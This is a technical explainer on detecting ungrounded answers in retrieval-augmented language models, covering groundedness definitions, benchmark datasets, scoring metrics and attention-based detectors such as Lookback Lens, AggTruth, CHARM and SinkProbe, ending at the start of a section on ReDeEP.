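# Detecting context-unfaithful generation from attention patterns and hidden states

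## What ungrounded answers are, and how detectors of them are built and scored

A language model produces ungrounded text when it is given documents to answer from but writes something they contradict or do not support. This matters most in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common design for question-answering systems in which a search component fetches passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model is meant to base its answer on them. Supplying documents reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In *RefChecker*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) had people check the claims of seven models. On average, 25% of claims contradicted the reference when the models answered from memory, 13% when they had retrieved passages and 6% when they had a clean source text, though the questions differed between settings. Some detectors of ungrounded text compare the finished answer with its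 source. Others examine the model's internal computation, on the idea that it should differ when the model copies from a passage and when it fills a gap with something learned in training.

### Groundedness, factuality and knowledge conflict

Suppose a model's context is this invented passage: "The Kestrel Bridge opened in May 1998. It is 62 metres long and carries pedestrians and cyclists across the River Wenn." A user asks when the bridge opened and who can use it, and the model answers: "The bridge opened in May 1998. Pedestrians and cyclists can use it free of charge." The last three words are ungrounded because the passage doesn't mention fees. They may still be true, since few footbridges charge a toll. An answer is grounded if its context supports it, whether or not it is factual, meaning true of the world. If the passage has the wrong year, for example, "May 1998" is grounded but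 false.

A knowledge conflict is a mismatch between the context and the model's parametric knowledge, which is what its weights stored during training. Suppose the model learned 1996 as the opening year, but the context gives 1998. The conflict exists before the model writes anything, and the model can still give either the grounded answer, 1998, or the ungrounded one, 1996. Ungrounded text can also appear without a conflict, as with "free of charge", where the model only supplied a likely ending. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) also separates knowledge conflicts from ungrounded answers, since conflicts can lead to such answers but do not always do so. Its detector is meant for cases where the retrieved context is accurate and relevant.

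Researchers have not settled on terms for ungrounded text. Most call it "hallucination", a word that also covers plain falsehoods. Hu and colleagues distinguish faithfulness to the input from factuality, and label each claim as entailed by the reference, contradicted by it, or neutral if the reference is insufficient to decide. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) calls contradictions of the context intrinsic and unverifiable additions extrinsic. *The HalluRAG Dataset* (Ridder and Schilling, 2024) defines a "closed-domain" hallucination as a statement that is not grounded in the supplied context, whether or not it is factually accurate.

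Anyone who labels data must decide whether a true statement counts as ungrounded when the source doesn't support it. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) decide that it does, so a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards is an error if the source doesn't mention payment. They give two reasons. Models often get such details wrong, partly because their stored knowledge goes out of date, and RAG systems usually instruct the model not to add unsupported facts. They also give these spans an extra label so that users with a laxer standard can exclude them. In *CORTEX*, Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) apply the strict rule, and their detector flags sensible advice that appears nowhere in the retrieved passages. They argue that this is right for customer support that must keep to approved documents, but that it would penalise useful content in an open-ended assistant.

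### The parts of a transformer that detectors use

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector, and its value at a given layer is the token's hidden state. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses Qwen2.5 models whose hidden states have between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers.

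Each layer makes two additions to the state:

middle state = previous state + sum of the attention heads' outputs

new state = middle state + output of the feed-forward network

Every component adds its output to the state, so the state is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. An analyst can therefore examine each component's contribution separately.

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It gives each token so far a weight, and the weights sum to one. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023 used in much of this research, has 1,024 heads. As the model is about to write "1998" in the bridge answer, one head might put 0.7 of its weight on "1998" in the passage and spread the rest thinly over other tokens. The weights show only where the head takes information from. A separate matrix, the output-value matrix, determines what the head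 adds to the state. In copying heads, this matrix tends to raise the probability of the tokens the head attends to. The standard test for copying heads combines the matrix with the model's input and output vocabularies and counts how many of the eigenvalues are positive. Sun and colleagues estimate this with a method that takes less compute.

The feed-forward network (FFN) processes each token's state separately. It contains many pairs of key and value vectors. The better the state matches a key, the more of the paired value the FFN adds to the residual stream. Interpretability researchers widely believe that these pairs store much of what a model learned in training, so some detectors treat a large FFN contribution as a sign of recall.

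After the last layer the model multiplies the state by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this last step early. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer, normalises it and multiplies it by the same matrix:

distribution at layer *l* = softmax(LayerNorm(state at layer *l*) × unembedding matrix)

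The result is a rough picture of what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In the bridge case, the lens might give "1998" a probability of 60% before one FFN and 35% after it, with the difference going to "1996". That would suggest that recall was displacing the passage's answer. The picture is rough because the model was never trained to produce usable predictions from its middle layers. Sun and colleagues describe the measures they build from such components as proxies.

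A detector can record these quantities while the generator writes, or it can run the finished text through a model afterwards. The second method also works with an observer model (a model that did not write the answer), so it can be used when the generator's internals are not accessible.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from RAGTruth, a dataset of 17,790 answers with their ungrounded spans marked. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to six models from 2023: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the chat versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The inputs are 989 everyday questions with three web passages each, 1,033 requests to describe a restaurant or nightlife venue from structured Yelp data, and 943 requests for a news summary. Two annotators marked each answer independently, with a third review where they differed considerably. The two annotators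 agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of spans.

The annotators sorted ungrounded spans into conflicts with the context and baseless additions, and marked each as evident or subtle. Baseless additions were much more common, especially in question answering. Overall, 43.1% of answers contain at least one ungrounded span. The share is 29.1% for question answering and 68.6% for the Yelp descriptions. Some of the errors marked in the Yelp descriptions come from a convention that counts it as a baseless claim when a model treats an empty field as a "no". GPT-4 has ungrounded text in 406 of its 2,965 answers, and Mistral has it in 1,953.

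RAGTruth has several weaknesses. Its six generators are three years old, and its question-answering contexts are short, about 1,300 characters on average by the count of Chen and colleagues. Later researchers have added generators, with labels of uneven quality. Sun and colleagues had three annotators label answers by Llama-3-8B, whereas *LEMON* (2026) uses a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to label the answers of three newer models, and reports that its main fault is flagging too much. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a refined annotation that differs from RAGTruth's original labels in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original had no marked span. In one overlooked error, the source reported 100 ill people, 95 of them passengers and five crew, but the answer reported 100 passengers and five crew. Under the original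 labels, a detector that flagged this error would have been marked wrong. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) adds that the generators sampled their answers with some randomness. RAGTruth holds only one answer per model and input, so an ungrounded answer in it may be one that the model would seldom repeat. The same paper warns that artifacts in the data may correlate with the labels.

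HalluRAG addresses a different problem, the uncertainty about what a model saw in training. Ridder and Schilling took sentences from Wikipedia articles newer than 22 February 2024, after the models they tested had been trained, and had GPT-4o write a question about each. Every question appears in two prompts, one with the relevant passage and one with an unrelated passage, which makes the question unanswerable. The dataset contains 19,731 labelled sentences generated by Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o assigned the labels and agreed with human labels on 97.8% of the 274 sentences that people also labelled. *LUMINA* (2025) uses only the answerable questions.

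Dolly with accurate context, usually written Dolly (AC), is much smaller. It is the part of the benchmark by Hu and colleagues that gives the model a clean source text, and it has 100 inputs for summarization, closed question answering and information extraction. The researchers picked these from 1,000 candidates because four models seemed to make errors on them most often, so error rates on Dolly (AC) don't show how often models make errors in ordinary use. One of the four models, Falcon-40B-Instruct, was also the judge. With so few inputs, a modest gap between two detectors may be due to chance.

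Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built most of *HaluEval* by having ChatGPT write errors deliberately. They gave it a source, a question and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible wrong answer, such as "U.S. Highway 70" for "U.S. Highway 60". ChatGPT wrote two candidates under different instructions and then chose the more convincing one. This produced 30,000 samples across question answering, dialogue and summarization. The dataset also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses with human labels, but these answer general queries and are more relevant to factuality than to groundedness.

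Errors written on request are a poor substitute for natural ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier that reached an F1 (a score explained below) of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66–69% on RAGTruth and on their own set of naturally occurring errors. By contrast, ChatGPT, prompted to spot the question-answering errors in HaluEval, was right only 62.6% of the time in the original tests. The most likely explanation is that answers written on request share some stylistic pattern that a classifier can learn in training and that has little to do with whether the source supports them. A high score on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a real system.

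### Labels for tokens, spans and whole answers

The bridge answer has 15 words. If each word is one token, token labels mark three of them, "free of charge", as ungrounded. A span label marks those three words as one unit. A sentence label marks all nine words of the second sentence as ungrounded, including six that are grounded, and a response label marks the whole answer.

Researchers often convert one kind of label into another. Rathmayr and colleagues reduce RAGTruth's span labels to one label per response, which counts as ungrounded if any of its spans is. Furumai and colleagues apply each of HalluRAG's sentence labels to every token in the sentence, which introduces known errors into the target labels. Finer labels are harder to predict. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to find errors in RAGTruth's responses, its F1 was 63.4% for whole answers but 28.3% for spans, measured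 by character overlap with the human-marked spans.

### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector scores five answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where a higher score means more suspect, and only the answers at 0.8 and 0.6 are ungrounded.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen ungrounded answer scores above a randomly chosen grounded one. The two ungrounded and three grounded answers here make six pairs. Each ungrounded answer scores above two of the three grounded ones, so AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

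Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really ungrounded. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each ungrounded answer, going down the ranking. Here precision is 1/2 at the first ungrounded answer and 2/3 at the second, so average precision is 0.58. Guessing would score roughly the share of ungrounded answers in the data, which is 0.4 here.

Computing F1 requires a cut-off. At 0.5, the detector flags three answers, two of which are ungrounded, so precision is 2/3. Recall, the share of ungrounded answers it catches, is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 lowers F1 to 0.5, although the detector has not changed. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore fix the cut-off at 0.5 in advance. Choosing the best one on the test data would give only an upper bound on F1.

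F1 also depends heavily on how common errors are. On RAGTruth's Yelp task, a rule that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.81 over the full dataset. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.78 on the test portion, with 100% recall and 64% precision, a result that is hard to distinguish from flagging every answer. F1 is lower where errors are rare. The probe of Rathmayr and colleagues scores 0.76 over the whole test set, but about 0.40 on the two generators that err in roughly a tenth of their answers.

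AUROC does not change with the error rate in this way, which makes it convenient for comparisons but misleading when errors are rare. It can also rise when a test pools generators with very different error rates, because a detector can then improve its ranking by recognising the generator. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tokens are ungrounded, and a detector ranks 95 grounded tokens first, then all 50 ungrounded ones, then the remaining 855 grounded ones. Each ungrounded token ranks above 90% of the grounded ones, so AUROC is 0.90. But a reader going down the list sees 95 false alarms before the first real error, and average precision is only 0.20. If half of the 1,000 tokens were ungrounded and a tenth of the grounded ones still came first, AUROC would again be 0.90, but average precision would be 0.76.

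The same gap appears in real results. Furumai and colleagues tested SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states, on the tokens of RAGTruth's question-answering task, using hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.89 and its average precision was 0.39. A baseline with near-chance ranking had an average precision of 0.048, which implies that about 5% of the tokens are ungrounded. HalluRAG applies each sentence's label to all of its tokens, which makes ungrounded tokens far more common. On that dataset, SAPLMA had a lower AUROC, 0.80, but a much higher average precision, 0.69. Average precision is the more useful measure for highlighting faulty phrases, provided the comparison stays within one dataset.

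### Five approaches

Current detectors take five main approaches:

1. Some compare the attention that a model's heads give to the context with the attention they give to the words the model has already written.
2. Others weigh signs of copying from the context, found in attention heads, against signs of recall from training, found in FFNs.
3. A detector can also measure how far the model's predictions or hidden states change when the documents are absent.
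4. Probes are small classifiers that learn from labelled examples to tell grounded from ungrounded text by its hidden states.
5. Text-only checkers, such as entailment models and prompted language models, compare the answer with its source and use no internal signals from the generator.

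## First approach: compare attention on the passage with attention on the model's own words

As a model writes an answer, each attention head divides its weight between the context and the words the model has already written. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that the share going to the model's own words grows when the text becomes ungrounded. Most earlier detectors used hidden states and dealt with questions that came without documents. *Lookback Lens* argued that attention is a more natural signal when there are documents, because people can interpret it directly as the weight the model gives to the context. The paper's detector, also called Lookback Lens, became a common baseline. Later researchers have built on it and found weaknesses in its original tests.

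### The lookback ratio

For one head, at the step where the model is about to write its next token:

context mean = total attention on the context ÷ number of context tokens

generated mean = total attention on the generated text ÷ number of generated tokens

lookback ratio = context mean ÷ (context mean + generated mean)

A ratio of 0.5 means that the head gives the average context token as much attention as the average generated token. A higher ratio means that it gives the average context token more.

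Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each generated token yields a vector of 1,024 ratios, one per head. The detector averages these vectors over the tokens in a span. Logistic regression then multiplies each averaged ratio by a learned coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the span is grounded.

Chuang and colleagues chose spans in two ways. The first uses given spans, whose boundaries come from the annotation, so each span is entirely grounded or entirely ungrounded. In the bridge answer from the previous section, "free of charge" would be one span and the twelve words before it another. A system in use has no such annotation, so the second method slides a window of eight tokens along the answer and treats a window as ungrounded if any token in it is. If each word is one token, the bridge answer has eight windows, and the last three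 are ungrounded. The first of these contains seven grounded words and one ungrounded word, "free". Mixed windows like this are harder to classify than given spans.

### How the ratio changes with position

The ratio uses means because a context is usually much longer than the answer so far. As a result, the ratio depends on how many tokens the model has generated. Suppose the context has 100 tokens, and a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the context and 0.4 on the generated text. After 20 generated tokens, the context mean is 0.006 and the generated mean is 0.020, so the ratio is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.020) = 0.23. After 80 generated tokens, the generated mean is only 0.005, and the ratio is 0.55. The ratio has more than doubled, even though the head still divides its attention the same way. A longer context lowers the ratio. With 1,000 context tokens and 20 generated ones, the same split gives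 0.03.

A simpler measure is the total attention on the passage, which *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) uses in one version of its detector. This measure also has a problem with position, because a head that spreads its attention over all tokens gives the passage a smaller share as the answer grows. The table compares the two measures for a 100-token passage.

| Behaviour of the head | Measure | After 20 generated tokens | After 80 |
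|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.6 on the passage | Lookback ratio | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Always 0.6 on the passage | Total passage attention | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Spreads attention evenly over all tokens | Lookback ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spreads attention evenly over all tokens | Total passage attention | 0.83 | 0.56 |

Real heads behave in both ways and in others, so neither measure is free of position effects. Matys and colleagues propose giving the classifier one more input, the passage's share of all the tokens so far. Lookback Lens has no such input, but its classifier can partly correct for position by comparing heads. The reason is easiest to see if the ratio is written as odds:

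ratio ÷ (1 − ratio) = (attention on context ÷ attention on generated text) × (generated tokens ÷ context tokens)

The last factor is the same for every head at a given step. Suppose a second head divides its attention equally between the context and the generated text. Its ratio is 0.17 after 20 generated tokens and 0.44 after 80. Each head's ratio rises by about 0.3, but the gap between the two heads grows only from 0.06 to 0.10. A classifier that gives the two heads coefficients of opposite sign is therefore much less sensitive to position than either head's ratio alone.

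Training will produce such coefficients only if they improve the predictions. If errors tend to come late in answers, position predicts them, and the classifier does better by keeping the position effect. Chuang and colleagues used entailment models and hidden-state classifiers as baselines, which do not show how well position alone would predict errors.

Some evidence suggests that longer contexts do little harm to detection within one task. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, trained detectors on news summaries where article and summary together had up to about 1,200 tokens, and tested them on sequences of up to about 2,700. Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.739, within the range of 0.719 to 0.744 that it reached when they split the same data at random. The effect of position within the answer remains unclear,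 because the article makes up most of each sequence.

### Training data and same-task results

Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DM dataset and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries. Each question came with three documents, with the answer in the middle one. They decided against HaluEval because its errors were written on request. GPT-4o marked the ungrounded spans in each response and judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers to be correct.

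People checked GPT-4o's judgments on 70 summaries from XSum, another news dataset, and a majority agreed with 68 of them. In a similar check on 50 answers to questions, a majority agreed with 47. The raters saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised agreement. They also gave a single yes or no for each response, so the checks are weak evidence of whether GPT-4o placed the span boundaries correctly. Matys and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge. In their study, an expert annotated 75 samples and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.7 with GPT-4o, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They tested the same Llama-2 model on samples from the same two datasets, but GPT-4o accepted 74.4% of its summaries and 54.9% of its answers. The two studies used different prompts and samples, and such choices can evidently change the share of errors considerably.

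In the original test, Chuang and colleagues split the data for each task in half, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. On given spans, the AUROC was 0.912 for question answering and 0.888 for summaries. On windows, it was 0.871 and 0.853.

These figures are probably too high for two reasons. First, when the spans are given, the grounded examples are entire error-free responses, or all the text before the first error or after the last one, while the ungrounded examples are only the marked phrases. The two classes can therefore differ in length and position as well as groundedness, and the lookback ratio is sensitive to position.

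The second reason is the random split. Frasca and colleagues point out that it could put pieces of the same response in both the training and the test data. This matters most for windows, because neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so a classifier that memorised details of a training window would have an unfair advantage on its neighbour. The hidden-state classifiers' scores fit this explanation, at 0.948 to 0.974 on held-out windows from the same task but below 0.60 on the other task.

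Frasca and colleagues reproduced the original results from the published data, then made a new split that kept each response whole. On that split, with the original settings, Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.708 on Natural Questions and 0.719 on CNN/DM. They scored single tokens instead of windows, so part of the drop may come from the harder task. Matys and colleagues retrained Lookback Lens on windows and tested it on new datasets for the same kind of task. A detector trained on Natural Questions scored 0.752 on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, and one trained on CNN/DM scored 0.700 on XSum. For this model, an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 is therefore a more realistic estimate than 0.85 to 0.91.

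### Which heads carry the signal

Chuang and colleagues retrained the detector on selected heads and layers and tested it across tasks on predefined spans. The scores therefore show which heads help detect unfaithful text in both question answering and summarization.

| Heads used | Trained on questions, tested on summaries | Trained on summaries, tested on questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 0.853 | 0.820 |
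| 100 with the largest coefficients, of either sign | 0.828 | 0.811 |
| 10 with the largest coefficients, of either sign | 0.712 | 0.792 |
| 100 with the most positive coefficients | 0.754 | 0.744 |
| 100 with the most negative coefficients | 0.744 | 0.730 |
| Layers 13–16 (128 heads) | 0.812 | 0.782 |
| Layers 17–20 (128 heads) | 0.808 | 0.782 |
| Layers 29–32 (128 heads) | 0.664 | 0.714 |

A detector that uses only a tenth of the heads performs nearly as well as one that uses them all, and the middle layers are the most useful. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) ranks heads by how much their lookback ratios differ between the two classes in the training data, and also reports that a detector performs as well with only the top-ranked heads. Matys and colleagues usually got their best results with about half of the heads or more, though 10–20% was enough on some tasks. *LEMON* reports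 almost no correlation between the ratios of heads at the same position in two models, so the useful heads must be found separately for each model.

For heads with negative coefficients, more attention to the context makes the classifier more likely to label text as ungrounded, which complicates the original hypothesis. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that heads with positive coefficients ground the answer in the context, while those with negative coefficients keep it consistent with what the model has already written. A good answer would need both. They illustrate this with one response, in which the top positive heads attend less to the context during an ungrounded phrase and the negative heads attend to it slightly more.

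The negative coefficients could also arise because the heads' measurements are strongly correlated with each other, as Matys and colleagues found. In a regression with correlated inputs, a negative coefficient can correct for something that several inputs share, and position is an obvious candidate here. Matys and colleagues also compared total attention to the passage head by head. The average was higher for grounded text in most models and datasets, and in some datasets this was true of almost every head. That is hard to reconcile with a large group of heads that attend less to the context when the text is grounded, although their measure was not the lookback ratio. Both explanations may be partly right, but in either case a coefficient's sign is weak evidence of what a head does.

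### AggTruth: attention on the passage alone

Lookback Lens counts the entire prompt as context, including the system instructions and the question. AggTruth uses only the attention on the passage, which it summarizes for each head in one of four ways:

- **Sum** adds up the attention on all passage tokens.
- **CosSim** measures how similar the head's attention pattern is to those of the other heads in its layer, on the theory that heads become more alike when the model has no clear focus.
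- **Entropy** measures how widely the head spreads its attention.
- **JS-Div** measures how far the head's pattern is from the average pattern of its layer.

Entropy and JS-Div require weights that sum to one, so the method adds an entry for all the attention that falls outside the passage. Rescaling the weights instead would remove the information about how much attention the passage receives.

Matys and colleagues also question which step's attention should describe a token. To write the year in "opened in May 1998", the model computes its attention and then picks a token, so the attention is the same whether it picks "1998" or "1996". The choice first affects attention at the next step, when the model processes the new token as input. Matys and colleagues therefore suggest describing each token by the attention from the following step. The correction should matter most for detectors that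 score single tokens, because shifting a window of eight tokens by one step replaces only one of the eight.

Matys and colleagues tested four models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, again using logistic regression on windows of eight tokens. On Llama-2, AggTruth and Lookback Lens performed about equally well on new datasets for the same kind of task. The Sum version of AggTruth scored 0.723 on HotPotQA and 0.706 on XSum, compared with 0.752 and 0.700 for the retrained Lookback Lens. On Gemma-2, a hidden-state classifier did better than Sum on HotPotQA (0.824 against 0.742) but worse on XSum (0.582 against 0.617). The main advantage they claim for AggTruth is on tasks it was not trained for.

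The comparison is somewhat biased towards AggTruth, because Matys and colleagues tried several ways of selecting heads and reported the one that did best on a measure computed on the test sets. Sum scored 0.727 and 0.705 on Llama-2 using all heads, so selection made little difference to the same-task results for that model. They recommend Sum as the default because it is the fastest of the four and was the most stable across models.

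### CHARM: attention as a graph

AggTruth and Lookback Lens both reduce a head's attention to one number per step, so they lose track of which tokens the head attended to. CHARM, a detector by Frasca and colleagues, keeps this information by treating the text as a graph in which each token is a node. A link runs from a token to an earlier one if at least one head gives the earlier token more than 0.05 of its attention. The link carries the weights from all the heads, with those at or below 0.05 set to zero, and a marker shows whether the earlier token belongs to the prompt or the response.

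A small neural network then works through the graph in one to three rounds. In each round, every token collects a message from each of the earlier tokens it links to, averages them and updates its own vector. After two rounds, a token's vector can also reflect tokens two links away. If "charge" attends mainly to "free", for example, its vector can reflect whether "free" attended to the passage. A final layer turns each vector into a score.

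Frasca and colleagues prove that a single round of message passing can approximate lookback ratios to any desired accuracy, as long as the prompt and response have a maximum length. The network sends attention on the prompt and attention on the response to separate parts of the vector, adds up each part, counts the tokens, and computes the ratio from these totals. Training may not find this solution, however. The proof also assumes that the network adds the messages and keeps every link, whereas the tested version averages them and drops the weak links.

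All the detectors in the next table scored individual tokens from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the data split kept all tokens from the same response together. Frasca and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision.

| Detector | Natural Questions: AUROC | Average precision | CNN/DM: AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.498 | 0.162 | 0.544 | 0.082 |
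| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.730 | 0.362 | 0.713 | 0.203 |
| Lookback Lens, original settings | 0.708 | 0.310 | 0.719 | 0.174 |
| Lookback Lens, tuned | 0.719 | 0.343 | 0.744 | 0.197 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.748 | 0.403 | 0.754 | 0.227 |
| CHARM, attention and hidden states | 0.722 | 0.355 | 0.709 | 0.198 |

CHARM is the best detector here, but it only modestly outperforms a tuned Lookback Lens. Its AUROC is higher by 0.029 on Natural Questions and 0.010 on CNN/DM, and its average precision is higher by 0.060 and 0.030. Its average precision on CNN/DM summaries is still only 0.227, so at many cut-offs most of the tokens it flags would be false alarms.

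The links do contribute, since CHARM's AUROC on CNN/DM fell from 0.754 to 0.708 without them. Most of the useful information seems to be in the strongest links. On Natural Questions, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.5 cut the average number of links from about 14,900 to 1,100, but average precision fell only from 0.403 to 0.384.

Adding hidden states made CHARM worse on both datasets. Frasca and colleagues suspect that attention already contains most of the useful information when the task depends on a passage, so the network mainly fits chance patterns in the hidden states. On arithmetic problems, which have no passage, adding hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.808.

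### Attention sinks

Many heads put much of their attention on attention sinks, a few tokens that carry little meaning, especially the marker at the start of the input. Sinks distort the lookback ratio because attention on the opening marker counts as attention on the context, even though the marker contains nothing from the passage. Attention on sinks also often has little effect on the hidden state, since the vectors that heads copy from them tend to be small.

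Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector called SinkProbe from attention sinks. For each head, it calculates the average attention each token receives from later tokens and gives the highest few values to logistic regression, without recording which tokens they belong to. The highest value nearly always belongs to a prompt token, usually the opening marker, while the lower ones are more likely to belong to the generated answer. Binkowski and colleagues argue that sinks in the answer draw attention towards the model's own words, which would lower the lookback ratio and link the two detectors. They found that the classifier relies most on sinks with unusually large vectors, but they stress that this is a correlation and that nobody has yet tested whether sinks cause errors.

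SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a small margin. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension dataset, it scored 0.764 to 0.798 across four models, compared with 0.765 to 0.783 for Lookback Lens.

On TriviaQA, where the models answered general-knowledge questions from memory, Lookback Lens scored 0.811 to 0.868. It scored lower on SQuADv2, even though TriviaQA had no passage to look back at and the only "context" was the prompt. The labels in these tests record whether an answer matched a reference answer. To score this well without a passage, Lookback Lens must be detecting something besides neglect of a passage, perhaps a general sign that the model is unsure or that the question is hard. The same signal could explain part of its success when there is a passage.

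Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, also analyse attention as a graph, using a curvature measure to find bottlenecks in information flow. They associate faulty responses with too much self-attention, with attention spread thinly over earlier tokens, and with too much information passing through too few links, especially in the last layer. A simple shift of attention from context to generated text is therefore at best one of several possible patterns for a faulty answer.

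### Access to the attention weights

All these detectors need attention weights that ordinary software does not keep. For a 200-token answer to a 1,000-token passage, Llama-2-7B produces about 205 million attention weights for the passage alone. FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up transformers, computes attention in blocks and never stores the full set of weights. Matys and colleagues list this as a limitation of AggTruth. They also kept inputs within 4,096 tokens, because some models restrict attention to a sliding window and produce no weights for passage tokens outside it.

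A detector needs only summaries of the attention weights, however, and software can compute these while the model processes the text. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) extends FlashAttention-2 to do this for five detectors, including Lookback Lens and SinkProbe. It computes the summaries only for the response tokens, so standard software can still process the prompt.

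## Second approach: weigh copying from the passage against recall from memory

Attention weights don't show whether the information a head picks up reaches the answer, or what the FFNs add afterwards. In the bridge example, a copying head could put most of its attention on "1998" in the passage, and an FFN in a later layer could still push the prediction towards 1996, the year the model learned in training. A detector that measures only attention would miss this error. Sun and colleagues argue that ungrounded text appears when copying heads fail to carry the passage's content into the answer and the FFNs of the later layers add too much from memory. Their detector, ReDeEP, therefore scores each process and combines the two scores.

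### Confounding in other detectors

Sun and colleagues argue that earlier detectors mix up the influence of the context with the influence of memory. They call this confounding, where a third factor affects both what a researcher measures and the outcome.

Classifiers that look for ungrounded text in hidden states can confuse recall with the influence of the passage. Sun and colleagues regard a hidden state as the result of using the context to look something up in the model's stored knowledge, so the context shapes the state too. An unusual state may therefore reflect strong recall or just an unusual passage. Checkers that compare the answer with its source have the reverse problem, because stored knowledge also influences the answer's wording. Token probabilities mix the two influences. A model may give "1998" a high probability because the passage contains it, or "1996" because of its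 training, and we can't tell these cases apart from the probability alone.

This approach measures copying from the passage and recall from memory separately, then enters both in a regression, which is a standard way to adjust for a confounder.

This argument matters more for explaining errors than for detecting them. To explain why an answer went wrong, a researcher has to separate the influence of context from that of memory. A detector can work well with a signal that mixes the two, as long as the signal has the same relation to errors in new data as in the data used to build the detector. The solution also works only if each score captures just one of the two influences.

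### The external context score

The external context score measures how similar the current token is to the parts of the context that a head attends to. For one head and one token of the answer, the calculation has three steps:

1. Rank the context tokens by the attention the head gives them, and keep the top 10%.
2. Average the last-layer hidden states of these tokens.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this average and the last-layer hidden state of the current token.

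Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues chose 10% because a few tokens usually receive most of a head's attention.

The bridge passage has 21 words. If each is one token, the head keeps two of them, say "May" and "1998". Suppose for simplicity that their states are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which average to (0.8, 0.4). The score is then 0.89 if the current token's state is (0.6, 0.8), and −0.18 if it is (−0.6, 0.8). Averaging the scores over all tokens in the answer gives one score per head.

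Unlike the lookback ratio, this score does not depend on how much attention the context receives. A head with 90% of its attention on the passage and a head with 5% get the same score if they rank the same passage tokens highest. The score therefore does not depend directly on the number of generated tokens, as the lookback ratio does. Context length still matters. In a 1,000-token passage, the top 10% is 100 tokens, so any single fact has little effect on their average.

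The score may also be high for an answer that stays on the subject of the passage but changes a detail, because details such as "1996" and "1998" probably have similar hidden states.

### The parametric knowledge score

The parametric knowledge score measures how much one FFN changes the model's prediction. ReDeEP applies the logit lens to the state just before the FFN and again just after it, then measures the distance between the two probability distributions. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

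JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of *p* × ln(*p*/*m*).

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "1998", "1996" and "May":

| | 1998 | 1996 | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, before the FFN | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *q*, after the FFN | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| *m*, the average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

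The first half of the formula uses KL(*p* ‖ *m*) = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.45) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.309 − 0.162 + 0 = 0.147. By symmetry, KL(*q* ‖ *m*) is also 0.147, so the score is 0.147 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Scores range from 0, when the FFN changes nothing, to ln 2, or about 0.693.

The score does not depend on which way the FFN moves the prediction. If the FFN had moved it from "1996" to "1998", in line with the passage, the score would also be 0.147. Calling the score a measure of recall therefore assumes that FFNs mainly contribute stored knowledge.

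### How ReDeEP finds copying heads

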